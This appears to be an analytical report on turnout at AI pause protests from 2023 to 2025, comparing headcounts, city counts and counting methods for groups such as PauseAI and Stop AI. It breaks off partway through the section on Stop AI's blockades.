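# Turnout and growth of the AI pause protests, 2023 to 2025

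## Who protests for an AI pause, and what can be counted?

Since May 2023, small groups of activists in Europe, North America and elsewhere have demonstrated for an AI pause, usually meaning a halt to training more powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and keep them under democratic control. These systems are called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Most of the protesters fear that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them, and that human extinction could follow. They tend to gather outside the offices of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, or near the international summits on AI.

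### The groups and their demands

The call for a pause came slightly before the protests. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

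Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group's first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The letter had asked for a pause of a minimum length. PauseAI (2024) instead proposes allowing the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their developers can guarantee safety, and never if controlling them turns out to be impossible. It defines these as systems with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10^25 arithmetic operations spent on training, or capabilities that experts expect to exceed GPT-4's. A treaty would create an international agency, similar to the one for atomic energy, to approve large training runs and model releases.

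PauseAI has also campaigned for a smaller commitment. On its sign-up page for a London march in February 2026, it asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause "in principle", meaning that they would stop if every other developer stopped too and independent auditors verified it. The group's marches are legal, and it arranges them with the police. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, describe protests as a way to show how many people want a pause and how serious they are, which would make turnout a large part of a protest's purpose.

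PauseAI is a federation whose international body, PauseAI Global, gives new national organisations their initial funding and coordinates campaigns across countries. PauseAI US is separate. Miller (2026), the director of PauseAI UK, describes it in *One year of PauseAI UK* as fully independent, with only informal collaboration. According to PauseAI's legal page, it has been a California nonprofit since January 2024. Its founder, Holly Elmore, wants an international treaty to pause frontier development, and the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* profile lists public education, community-building and lobbying among the organisation's methods. In the late summer of 2026, PauseAI withdrew its endorsement from the leadership of PauseAI US, objecting to attacks on people's character, according to the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* (2026). A newspaper report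 of "a PauseAI protest" may therefore refer to either PauseAI or PauseAI US.

Stop AI formed in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. Its co-founders are Guido Reichstadter, Derek Allen and Sam Kirchner, according to a press release by the group (Stop AI, 2025). In its proposal, Stop AI demands that governments permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smarter than humans, rather than pause its development. It also demands that they destroy all existing models at or above the level of GPT-4. The group argues that no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe forever, so the ban would remain whatever later research found.

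Stop AI's methods also differ, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares them with those of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. In October 2024 Stop AI announced a sit-in to barricade the entrance of OpenAI's office, and one of its organisers stressed in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that the group refuses to work with anyone who is not peaceful. Its long-term plan is to bring 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. That research concerned the overthrow of governments, as Stop AI itself notes, so it is unclear whether the threshold applies to banning a technology.

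Two newer groups appear in the figures for 2026. Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. They call for legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would decide how AI should develop. Despite its name, the group states on its website, "We're not pulling the plug on AI."

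Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco campaign, wants a halt. On the event page for its March 2026 march, it asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to commit publicly to stop developing frontier models if every other lab in the world credibly did the same (Stop The AI Race, 2026). The organisers had made that request to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in September 2025. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) quotes Michael Trazzi as the campaign's spokesman.

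### Which protests belong in the count

A demonstration counts as an AI pause protest if its organisers announced it as a call to halt frontier AI development, or if they are a group that exists to demand such a halt. The halt may be temporary, permanent or conditional on rivals stopping too. Stop AI's blockades therefore count, as does PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, although that protest was about broken safety commitments.

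A count of pause protests excludes most other protests about AI. In July 2025 alone, student groups in Pittsburgh demonstrated against a summit on building data centres, voice actors in Mexico City demanded rules on voice cloning, and the campaign No Azure for Apartheid protested against Microsoft's business with the Israeli military. Some of these protesters may well favour a pause, but governments and companies could meet all of their demands and continue training larger models. Including them would measure discontent with AI in general, which is much more widespread and may grow at a different rate.

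Joint marches are harder to classify. For the London march of February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug ran separate sign-up pages with separate demands. PauseAI (2026) said in a press release that the marchers were calling on company heads to back a pause. Pull the Plug used its form, *March Against The Machines*, to ask the government to fund citizens' assemblies. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered the march as a request for a pause, while Transformer's reporter heard a lot about data centres, water use and artists' livelihoods. The march meets the rule because one of its organisers exists to demand a pause, but its total turnout is not a count of pause supporters. Miller thinks the two groups were present in equal numbers. When a commenter suggested counting only half the crowd for PauseAI, Miller replied that many people had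 come for both causes and that half was a bit too low.

The San Francisco protesters are a similar mixture. *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* cites an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that about half the participants come from "random anti-data-center-type groups". Others care about the exact wording. The novelist Robin Sloan joined the campaign's march in July 2026 but would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

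Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, on October 20, 2026, narrowly counts as a pause protest. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that the protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development as well as more thoughtful regulation. However, the walkout's partners included a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race, so its turnout is not readily comparable with that of PauseAI's own protests in earlier years. The London march by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug on December 5, 2026 does not count, because a halt to building data centres is not a halt to training. The marchers wanted regulation and an end to data centre expansion, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

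### The measures

Peak turnout is the largest number of people present at one moment of a protest. Whole-day attendance counts everyone who took part at any time, including in meetings attached to the protest, so it is always at least as large as the peak. For the London march of February 2026, Miller gives about 300, explains that such figures tend to reflect the most people present at one time, and cites Pull the Plug's 500 as a rival, less cautious estimate. Transformer reports 300 as the peak and 500 as the total for the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. If that is right, the two estimates are compatible because they measure different things.

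Registrations count people who sign up before the event because they intend to come. The total depends on when someone checks the counter and how many counters there are. The page PauseAI used for that march has shown 24 people "Going", whereas a commenter on Miller's post counted 227 sign-ups, probably at a later date. Stop The AI Race offered a second, anonymous registration on another website.

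The number of cities matters mainly for a coordinated protest day, when people in several places respond to a common call to protest on or around one date. Each city and each country counts once, however many people attend. An announced protest that nobody attended should not add to either count.

Here, a chapter means a national PauseAI organisation, and a local group is a smaller unit within a country. PauseAI US is therefore one chapter, though it says it has founded over 50 local groups. Activists use the word "chapter" more loosely. When Miller writes that "chapters are popping up across the UK", the word must mean local groups.

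Members are people who have registered with a group, which may take only a minute. Volunteers give time, and their number depends on how much time someone must give to be counted. Miller estimates that PauseAI UK has about 20 volunteers who spend more than three hours a month working behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 if the count includes everyone who turns up fairly reliably when asked.

### One afternoon, several correct numbers

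Suppose a pause group and a group for AI regulation hold a joint march in a capital city. On the pause group's page, 150 people register, and 110 register on its partner's page. Thirty people register on both, so 230 different people have registered. On the day of the march, 140 of them come, along with 80 people who had not registered.

At noon, 120 people attend the opening rally. By half past one, the march has grown to its peak of 160. Some walkers go home and others arrive late. At four o'clock, 90 people, 25 of whom skipped the march, meet in a church hall to discuss what they have heard. Of the 160 at the peak, 70 came only for a pause, 50 only for regulation and 40 for both. Meanwhile, five people hold placards in a second city, and five more do so in the capital of a neighbouring country.

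| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Peak turnout of the march | 160 |
| Whole-day attendance in the capital | 220 |
| Registrations with the pause group | 150 |
| Registrations with either group, each person once | 230 |
| People at the peak who wanted a pause | 110 |
| Cities | 3 |
| Countries | 2 |

All of these figures are correct. Adding the rally, the march and the hall to get 370 would be wrong, because it counts many people two or three times. Even the correct figures can mislead when one protest is compared with another. Suppose the pause group marched alone a year earlier and had 110 people at its peak. Its own following would not have grown, but comparing the two peaks would show a rise of 45%, and comparing last year's peak with this year's whole-day figure would show a doubling.

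### Why the measures move apart

A longer programme raises attendance over the whole day but not at the peak. Registrations can rise without any increase in turnout, since signing up is free, and turnout can exceed registrations when a partner brings people who signed up elsewhere. A conference also helps. Miller finds it easier to get sign-ups for a speaker event than for a protest, and so holds the two close together and invites the same people to both.

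The number of cities with protests can rise while the crowd in one city shrinks. If a hundred supporters who used to travel to London protest in ten home towns instead, the number of cities goes up by ten and London's crowd shrinks by a hundred. More PauseAI UK local groups, however, should mean a larger crowd in a single city, because Miller says one of their core tasks is to advertise protests and help organise transport to them. The number of countries has a further weakness as a measure of growth, because it rises when one person protests in a new country but not when more people join a protest in London.

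The number of chapters depends partly on administrative decisions. PauseAI UK used to be a division of PauseAI Global and became a separate organisation under the federated model, which required no new supporters. Likewise, PauseAI could remove PauseAI US from its list of national chapters even if no protesters had quit.

If membership means everyone who ever registered, it can only go up, even in a year when fewer people protest. Organisers have to bring people out again for every protest, and much of the turnout depends on how hard a few people work. Miller blames the low turnout at a PauseAI UK protest in February 2025 on having been too busy to organise it properly.

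## How many people came to PauseAI's single-city protests?

PauseAI's single-city protests have been small. The largest between May 2023 and December 2025 drew about 60 people to Google DeepMind's London office. Two men with a table held the first protest outside that office. Most of the protests in between have no known attendance figure.

PauseAI's list of past protests gives dates and places, but no attendance, for 15 protests from May 2023 to February 2024. Fourteen of them were each held in a single city, and the other was the international protest of October 2023. PauseAI marks two of the 14 as not officially its own. The list appears to include only protests that took place, since it omits one that PauseAI had planned at the United Nations in New York for July 18, 2023. PauseAI labels that protest as cancelled in an index of its web pages.

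### The first week

PauseAI calls the Brussels protest of May 23, 2023 its first public action, but its own list includes two earlier protests. The first was in London, where campaigners planned four days of protest from May 19, at Google DeepMind in King's Cross and outside a conference in the east of the city, and hoped for up to 30 people. Foot (2023), in *Watch out! The robots are coming*, found two at DeepMind: Alistair Stewart, a master's student, and Joseph Miller, an AI research engineer who later became director of PauseAI UK. Others may have come at different times, but Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* still described it as a two-man protest in 2025.

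PauseAI called a three-day picket outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, to start on May 20. Its announcement, *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023), gives no expected turnout, and no count from the picket has turned up.

The figure for Brussels is firmer. PauseAI asked its supporters to gather outside Microsoft's premises there for a little over an hour around noon, while the company was holding an event on AI, according to its page for the protest (PauseAI (2023)). In *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, Politico reporter Volpicelli (2023) counted five members of the group. One worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation concerned with threats to human survival, and another was a robotics student. Meindertsma told Volpicelli that most members worked in tech or had a background in AI safety, so the protest had hardly reached the general public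 yet. PauseAI's group on the messaging app Discord had about 140 members at the time, though many of them may have lived too far away to come.

The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, spoke at University College London (UCL) in a 985-seat hall. Reporters differ on how many people protested outside. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, reported seeing "a half-dozen young men" with signs, one of them speaking into a megaphone. The Verge reported a handful of protesters, and MIT Technology Review reported two or three hecklers. People may have come and gone as the long queue moved past, or the reporters may have been describing different things, since someone who holds a sign quietly is a protester but not a heckler. About six is therefore the better estimate of turnout.

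This is one of the two protests that PauseAI does not officially count as its own. Stewart, who helped organise it, told Kahn that the group outside UCL was not affiliated with PauseAI. But the two groups were closely linked. Stewart had been at the PauseAI stall outside DeepMind only days earlier, and by October Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, was calling him one of PauseAI's British founders. The UCL protest was still an AI pause protest, because the protesters demanded a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Adding the turnouts of the two London protests would overstate how many people took part that week, because at least one person was involved in both.

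### Many protests, few figures

PauseAI held seven more protests between June and August 2023, four of them in London. None has an attendance figure.

The first was a candlelit vigil at the United Nations headquarters in New York on June 3. On June 8 the group went to Parliament Square in London to demand an international summit on pausing AI, and on June 16 it went to the convention centre in Melbourne where Altman was due to speak. It then called a two-hour protest for June 29 at the Office for AI, a British government unit. The only evidence for these four is PauseAI's own list and announcements. The press release for June 29 (PauseAI (2023)) contains a page of remarks from "PauseAI protesters", but PauseAI wrote it before the event, so it cannot show how many people came.

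The evidence for the other three protests is a little better. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another campaign group, reported in its newsletter that protesters gathered outside the Foreign Office in London on July 13 and 18 to ask the United Nations Security Council for a global pause on the largest training runs. It later reported that PauseAI's Dutch supporters met in The Hague for an hour in the late afternoon of August 11, where they gave speeches, talked to local residents and handed out flyers. Neither report gave attendance figures.

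The timing probably kept these crowds down, because all four London protests and the one in The Hague fell on working days. The same few organisers were also asking people to come out every two or three weeks. Attendance nearer to ten than to a hundred is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, and replacing the missing counts with zero or five would create a trend that no evidence supports.

The second protest that PauseAI lists as unofficial took place at Meta's San Francisco office on September 29, 2023. Holly Elmore's call for it, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, asked the company to stop publishing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run or alter it. IEEE Spectrum's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI* reports that protesters gathered but gives no headcount. It is doubtful that this counts as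 a pause protest, because Meta could have kept its weights private without pausing training.

The most surprising gap in the turnout figures is for Bletchley Park, where PauseAI protested on November 1, 2023, outside the first AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies called by the British prime minister. Journalists from many countries were nearby. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, described heavy rain, high metal fences and "tens of police on bikes, horses and on foot". She interviewed one protester, Kabir Kumar, and noted what the placards said, but did not give the number of protesters. PauseAI (2023) didn't either, though its page on the protest includes the group's demands, a press release and a mention of coverage in New Scientist. The police may well have outnumbered the protesters, but no published source confirms this.

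On the evening of Monday, February 12, 2024, protesters stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters as employees left work. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* reported "dozens" of them. This was the first of these protests with a reported attendance clearly above half a dozen, although "dozens" could mean 25 people or 70.

Not all of the protesters were there for PauseAI. The other organiser was No AGI, led by Sam Kirchner, who later co-founded Stop AI. PauseAI US has since said, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that it did most of the organising. The protesters also wanted OpenAI to give up military work. The company had recently removed a ban on military uses from its usage policy and had reportedly taken on the Pentagon as a client. Some protesters may have cared more about ending military work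 than about a pause.

### The earlier British peak

No single-city protest with a known date was found for the 16 months after February 2024. PauseAI instead called international protests in May 2024, November 2024 and February 2025, some of which included protests in London. One of the London protests may have been the group's largest in Britain up to then.

Miller writes that PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people when he began to spend most of his time on the group, about a year before his 2026 review. That protest must therefore have taken place before June 2025. It was probably not the February 2025 protest in Parliament Square, where Valentine Jones reported around 20 people in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*.

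October 21, 2023 is a good candidate for the date of PauseAI's largest single-city protest. The day before, Foot reported that activists were about to hold their "biggest protest yet" in Parliament Square, but this was an organiser's hope, and no count has been found to confirm it. London's protest in May 2024 could equally have been larger. This evidence doesn't establish which protest was the largest. The size of the largest protest is also uncertain, because "fewer than 50" is only an upper limit and could mean 48 people or 30.

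### Google DeepMind, June 30, 2025

PauseAI returned to DeepMind's office on a Monday evening in the summer of 2025, two years after the two-man stall. The group complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety testing reports it had promised. Loubser describes the protesters staging a mock trial of the company outside the office.

Fewer people came than the organisers had hoped. In the week before the protest, Foot wrote in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that PauseAI was expecting more than 100. The sign-up page listed 100 people as "Going" (PauseAI, 2025), so the hope had some basis.

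A roundup of AI protests published that July put the turnout at about 60. Transformer later gave it as just "a few dozen". The two are compatible, since 60 is five dozen, but most readers would take "a few dozen" to mean 30 or 40. The figure of 60 deserves more weight because it is a specific number published within weeks of the protest. Transformer's phrase appeared some eight months later, in an article about a different and much larger march that mentioned the 2025 protest only as a comparison. Neither source says who counted, so a turnout in the forties is still possible.

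PauseAI's own statements do not show which figure is right. On its page about the protest, PauseAI (2025) calls it the group's biggest yet, and in a September newsletter PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest ever, but it gave no figure for either claim. The earlier British peak was fewer than 50, perhaps far fewer, so a crowd of either 45 or 60 could have been a record for PauseAI UK.

If 60 is right, there were six protesters for every ten registrations, though some protesters may never have signed up.

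### How many were local newcomers?

The protest came directly after PauseCon London, PauseAI's first training conference for volunteers, held on June 28 and 29. PauseAI UK's event page, *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), described the conference as "ending with our largest protest to date". The organisers wrote that, with so many supporters in one place, they would hold the protest, hand out flyers and recruit for the London group.

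Conference attendance is uncertain. The event page lists 96 people as "Went", but PauseAI reported over 50 attendees in its newsletter, and Miller remembers around 60 volunteers from around the world. The 96 is most likely the number of people who registered, relabelled after the event. The organisers had no reason to understate attendance by a third or more, so 50 to 60 is the safer range.

The conference drew 50 to 60 people, and the protest on Monday evening drew roughly 60. Nobody has published how many went to both. If everyone at the conference stayed for the protest, at most about ten protesters came from elsewhere. If three quarters stayed, there was room for some 15 to 22 others, and if only half stayed, 30 to 35. If turnout was 40 instead of 60, not everyone can have stayed. There was then room for at most two others if three quarters stayed, and for 10 to 15 if half did.

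Some conference-goers surely had to get home for work on Monday, but the organisers had presented the protest as the end of the programme and offered accommodation for up to 50 people. Loubser met one protester, Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia. It seems likely that more than half of the conference's attendees took part and that they made up most of the crowd.

The remaining protesters were not all newcomers either. PauseAI UK had brought around 20 people to Parliament Square in February, and any of them who skipped the conference could still have come on Monday. Some of the people at the conference were probably Londoners, though, and a few may have been new to the group. Probably no more than about 20 local people were at their first PauseAI protest, and the number could have been close to zero. So the turnout of 60 is better evidence of how many committed volunteers PauseAI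 could gather from several countries than of how many Londoners would protest for a pause.

The King's Cross protest did not draw hundreds of people. Loubser wrote that "hundreds more" had joined the call for a pause since the two-man protest of 2023, which may be true if it counts people who had signed up or expressed support.

### The second half of 2025

After its record protest, PauseAI UK held no more street protests that year. Miller's review lists a book launch party in September, a film screening in Parliament in October and a parliamentary debate in December. Activists went on hunger strike outside DeepMind in September, but PauseAI said it was not behind the strike.

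Around 25 people came to PauseAI's Amsterdam protest on December 13, by the organisers' own count (PauseAI (2025)). It is the group's only protest from these months with a turnout figure, and PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* had announced it beforehand. The protest targeted ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines capable of producing the most advanced AI chips. The protesters wanted ASML and the Dutch government to allow supplies only to customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence.

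PauseAI reported this figure itself, but it is believable, because an organisation that wanted to exaggerate would hardly have chosen a number as low as 25. It is also easier to interpret than the London figure, because no training weekend added to the Amsterdam crowd. PauseAI had planned to hold its second PauseCon in Brussels, close enough to send a delegation, from December 11 to 13, but the conference took place in February 2026 instead. The Amsterdam figure is therefore probably closer to what PauseAI could bring out in one city at the end of 2025 just by calling a protest.

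### All known single-city protests

An asterisk marks the two protests that PauseAI lists as not officially its own.

| Date | Place | Attendance | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 19–22, 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | 2 | Foot |
| From May 20, 2023 | San Francisco, OpenAI | No figure found | |
| May 23, 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft | 5 | Volpicelli |
| May 24, 2023* | London, UCL | About 6; "a handful"; 2 or 3 hecklers | Kahn; The Verge; MIT Technology Review |
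| June 3, 2023 | New York, United Nations | No figure found | |
| June 8, 2023 | London, Parliament Square | No figure found | |
| June 16, 2023 | Melbourne, convention centre | No figure found | |
| June 29, 2023 | London, Office for AI | No figure found | |
| July 13, 2023 | London, Foreign Office | No figure found | |
| July 18, 2023 | London, Foreign Office | No figure found | |
| August 11, 2023 | The Hague | No figure found | |
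| September 29, 2023* | San Francisco, Meta | No figure found | |
| November 1, 2023 | Bletchley Park | No figure found | |
| February 12, 2024 | San Francisco, OpenAI (with No AGI) | "Dozens" | VentureBeat |
| June 30, 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | About 60; "a few dozen" | Roundup of AI protests, July 2025; Transformer |
| December 13, 2025 | Amsterdam | About 25 | PauseAI |

Only London has figures from more than one year. Attendance outside DeepMind rose from two to about 60, but the earlier event was a stall run by two founders in the group's first week, while the later one was the closing event of an international conference. Comparing the two Dutch protests would be fairer, since PauseAI's supporters organised both without an accompanying conference, but nobody recorded the turnout in The Hague in August 2023.

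## How many cities and countries joined the coordinated protest days?

PauseAI announced protests in seven cities for October 2023 and eighteen for February 2025. The number for May 2024 was fourteen, according to one news report. Only four of these 39 local protests have a published headcount, and the largest was 30 to 40 people. PauseAI also called a coordinated protest in November 2024, but no count of cities was found.

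### October 21, 2023

The first coordinated protest day fell on a Saturday, eleven days before the Bletchley Park summit. The day before the protest, the organisers announced seven locations in six countries, according to *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. PauseAI's event page (2023) listed San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. A separate group, Align the World, organised the Ottawa protest.

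The plans had changed several times by then. In a newsletter from before the Meta protest of September 29, Campaign for AI Safety had also listed seven places, but of those, only San Francisco, London and The Hague made the final list. Jerusalem, Brussels and unnamed places in Italy and Germany were dropped. PauseAI promised eight countries in its press release, including Israel and Germany, a third more than were on the final list. *The International PauseAI Protest* (2023), a post of October 12, gave the number as seven.

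San Francisco is the only one of the seven cities with a known turnout. An attendee commented under the announcement that about 30 to 40 people had come, and an organiser shared photographs. The attendee knew roughly 80% of the protesters from the Bay Area's AI safety community and related circles, and doubted that the campaign had started an independent protest movement. Someone that sceptical had little reason to exaggerate the crowd, so the figure is believable, though it is one person's impression.

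There is much less evidence for the other six cities. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported afterwards that protests had taken place around the world, but named no cities. Copenhagen very probably took part. An invitation from January 2025, *2 PauseAI Copenhagen protest* (2025), is to the "second" PauseAI protest there, and the only earlier plan found for one is from October 2023. There is no count for London either.

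### May 13, 2024

The second coordinated day was a Monday, about a week before the AI summit in Seoul. An early draft of PauseAI's event page (2024) listed only San Francisco and Berlin. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, later reported for TIME that protests had taken place in thirteen countries, including the US, the UK, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) put the number of cities at fourteen and named New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo.

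The two figures are compatible, but only if each of the twelve countries other than the US had exactly one protest city. The US had at least two, San Francisco and New York.

Both figures probably came from the organisers. No reporter could have visited thirteen countries on one Monday, and PauseAI's website gives the same number, with the same six examples in the same order. Either Gordon got the number from PauseAI or PauseAI later got it from Gordon, so the two statements count as one piece of evidence. DailyAI's article quotes PauseAI's website and social media but doesn't describe any protest first-hand. Neither report names the other seven countries.

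The evidence is better for London and San Francisco. In London, Gordon found "20 or so" protesters outside the government's science and technology department and photographed them. In San Francisco, about a dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters that morning, according to KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause in Risky Frontier*.

PauseAI UK's largest protest before June 2025 drew fewer than 50 people and may have been held in May 2024 or October 2023. The London crowd of about 20 in May 2024 makes the October date more likely.

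San Francisco's crowd was less than half its October size, even though twice as many countries took part. The timing probably explains much of the drop, because most people can attend a protest more easily on a Saturday than on a Monday morning. When PauseAI and No AGI protested outside the same company in February 2024, they chose a Monday evening and drew "dozens".

### A worldwide total for May 2024

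London and San Francisco together had about 32 protesters, and the other twelve cities have no count. If each of those had between 3 and 15 people, they would add 36 to 180, for a worldwide total of roughly 70 to 210. The lower figure assumes an organiser and two friends in each city, and the upper figure assumes slightly more people than in San Francisco.

The true number was probably in the lower half of that range. London and San Francisco had held more PauseAI protests than most other cities, so their organisers had more practice and more people to call on. PauseAI's Brussels protest had drawn only five people a year earlier. If the uncounted cities averaged six to eight protesters, the total was between 100 and 130.

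This estimate also assumes that all fourteen protests took place. If three of the uncounted ones did not happen, the range would be about 60 to 170. One large crowd would matter less, since 40 people in New York instead of 15 would raise the upper limit by only 25.

### One organiser, one city

Very few people are needed to add a city to a coordinated protest day. The November 2024 protest coincided with the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes, in San Francisco. In *PauseAI Protest at UVic*, Trim (2024) promised to be outside at the University of Victoria in Canada "between classes" and suggested that anyone who found nobody there should hold a sign and talk to passers-by. Even if Trim stood there alone for an hour, Victoria would count as one city, the same as London with a crowd of 20.

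PauseAI encourages people to organise protests. In its index of web pages, it describes the guide to organising one with the words "It's not very hard!", and on its event pages it invites volunteers to add their own city or country.

A city count therefore mainly measures how many places have at least one person willing to organise a protest and stand in public with a sign. This matters because a group that wants an international treaty needs activists in many countries, and one determined organiser may later build a local group or a national chapter. But the count is almost no guide to how many other people would join these organisers.

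Small protests can also give organisers useful pictures. In the comments on the San Francisco protest of October 2023, one supporter argued that most people who hear the message do so later, through shared photographs and video. *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)* lists a "protest photoshoot", an information session and a twilight vigil in Victoria's programme for February 2025. A photograph of four people protesting in a new country may reach a larger audience than the protest itself, but that audience doesn't count towards turnout.

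### February 7–11, 2025

PauseAI spread its next coordinated protest over five days around the AI Action Summit in Paris. The list in PauseAI's *Next International Protest* has 18 cities in 16 countries:

- Twelve were in Europe: Paris, London, Berlin, Brussels, Zürich, Prague, Milan, Stockholm, Copenhagen, Oslo, Kristiansand and Trondheim.
- Three were in Africa: Kinshasa, Brazzaville and N'Djaména.
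- The others were New York, Victoria and Melbourne.

The New York organisers also expected 18 protests, since PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* mentions 17 others around the world. They may have counted the places on PauseAI's list, so their number does not confirm that the protests went ahead. The list still had no details for Zürich and Milan.

The list also doesn't quite match PauseAI's later account on its website, which describes the February protest as larger than the one in May 2024 and names Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo as additions. The list includes Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo, but no Kenyan city. A Kenyan protest may have joined late, in which case the total could have been 19 cities in 17 countries. PauseAI does not mention Chad or the Republic of the Congo among the additions, and it is unclear whether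 the protests in N'Djaména and Brazzaville took place.

San Francisco and Brazil were on the list for May 2024 but not for February, and Melbourne had replaced Sydney. So the rise from 14 to 18 cities was a net gain, since some cities dropped out and more than four were added.

London is the only city with a headcount from these five days. Around 20 people came to Parliament Square, about as many as Gordon had found in London nine months earlier.

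For several other cities, there is evidence that someone organised a protest but not that people attended. A week before the protests, *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* named New York, Stockholm and Paris alongside London. Jacobsen's *AI-Safety Protest Berlin* gave an address for the protest. The Copenhagen organiser promised printed signs for everyone who registered, and dinner afterwards at PauseAI's expense. New York had separate registration for Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, so adding up daily figures, if anyone had published them, could have counted the same person three times.

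### Did the number of places grow after May 2024?

The number of places probably grew a little, but the evidence is weak. The estimated totals in the table assume that every protest took place and that each uncounted city had 3 to 15 protesters. The one exception is London in October 2023, where the upper limit is just under 50 because PauseAI UK had not yet held a larger protest.

| Protest | Cities | Countries | Published headcounts | Estimated worldwide total |
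|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 21, 2023 | 7 | 6 | San Francisco: 30–40 | 50–165 |
| May 13, 2024 | 14 | 13 | London: about 20; San Francisco: about 12 | 70–210 |
| November 2024 | No figure found | No figure found | None found | |
| February 7–11, 2025 | 18 | 16 | London: about 20 | 70–275 |

The number of cities doubled between October 2023 and May 2024, then rose another 29% by February 2025. Over the same periods, the number of countries more than doubled, then rose another 23%. The February 2025 list gives no details for Zürich and Milan, and without them it has 16 cities in 14 countries, slightly more than in May.

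Other cities may have dropped out too. Two of the eight places in the October 2023 press release, Jerusalem and Berlin, were missing from the final list. If a quarter of the 18 cities also dropped out in February 2025, 13 or 14 would have remained, no more than in May 2024. But the May figure may also include protests that never happened, and the February figure may be missing at least one Kenyan protest.

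The headcounts do not show that the crowds grew. London had about 20 protesters both times, and the estimates of worldwide turnout overlap so much that it could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The PauseAI index, which runs into 2026, lists coordinated international protests in October 2023, May 2024, November 2024 and February 2025. The only later protests it lists each took place in a single city, such as Amsterdam's in December 2025. The index also has a page on events supporting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superintelligent AI, but events to promote a book are not protests.

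In June 2025 PauseAI brought volunteers from several countries to London for a conference and a protest, instead of coordinating protests in many cities. It held no coordinated day in the rest of 2025, so the last city count before the coordinated actions of autumn 2026 is from February 2025. This does not mean that PauseAI had fewer willing organisers, because some of the volunteers who came to London might otherwise have organised small protests at home.

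## How many people joined Stop AI's blockades and the hunger strikes?

Stop AI's protests in San Francisco were about as small as PauseAI's. The only one before 2026 with a known headcount by a reporter took place at OpenAI's headquarters on February 22, 2025. About 35 people came, five sat down in front of the doors, and police arrested three. In September 2025, three people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same few activists repeatedly took part in these actions.

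### The blockades of 2024

Stop AI grew partly out of PauseAI, and at least two of its first protesters were not new to the cause. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), both Kirchner and Reichstadter had previously been involved in PauseAI, which does not allow civil disobedience.

No headcount has been found for any of Stop AI's three blockades at OpenAI buildings in 2024, and the number of arrests is also unclear. The group blocked the road in front of OpenAI's offices on Third Street on September 12, then blocked the entrance to another OpenAI building, on Florida Street, on September 24 and October 21. These dates come from Stop AI's event page for the resulting trial, which names only Kirchner and Reichstadter as defendants.

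Before the October sit-in, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, by an organiser, suggested that a small group could cause trouble for the company and attract public attention, but that stopping AI development would require many communities to act together.

### February 22, 2025

The best-documented protest took place on a Saturday afternoon on Third Street. Stop AI advertised it as a legal protest to demand that the government shut down OpenAI and ban AGI, and that the FBI investigate the death of Suchir Balaji. Balaji, a former OpenAI employee, had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner ruled his November 2024 death a suicide, which his parents dispute.

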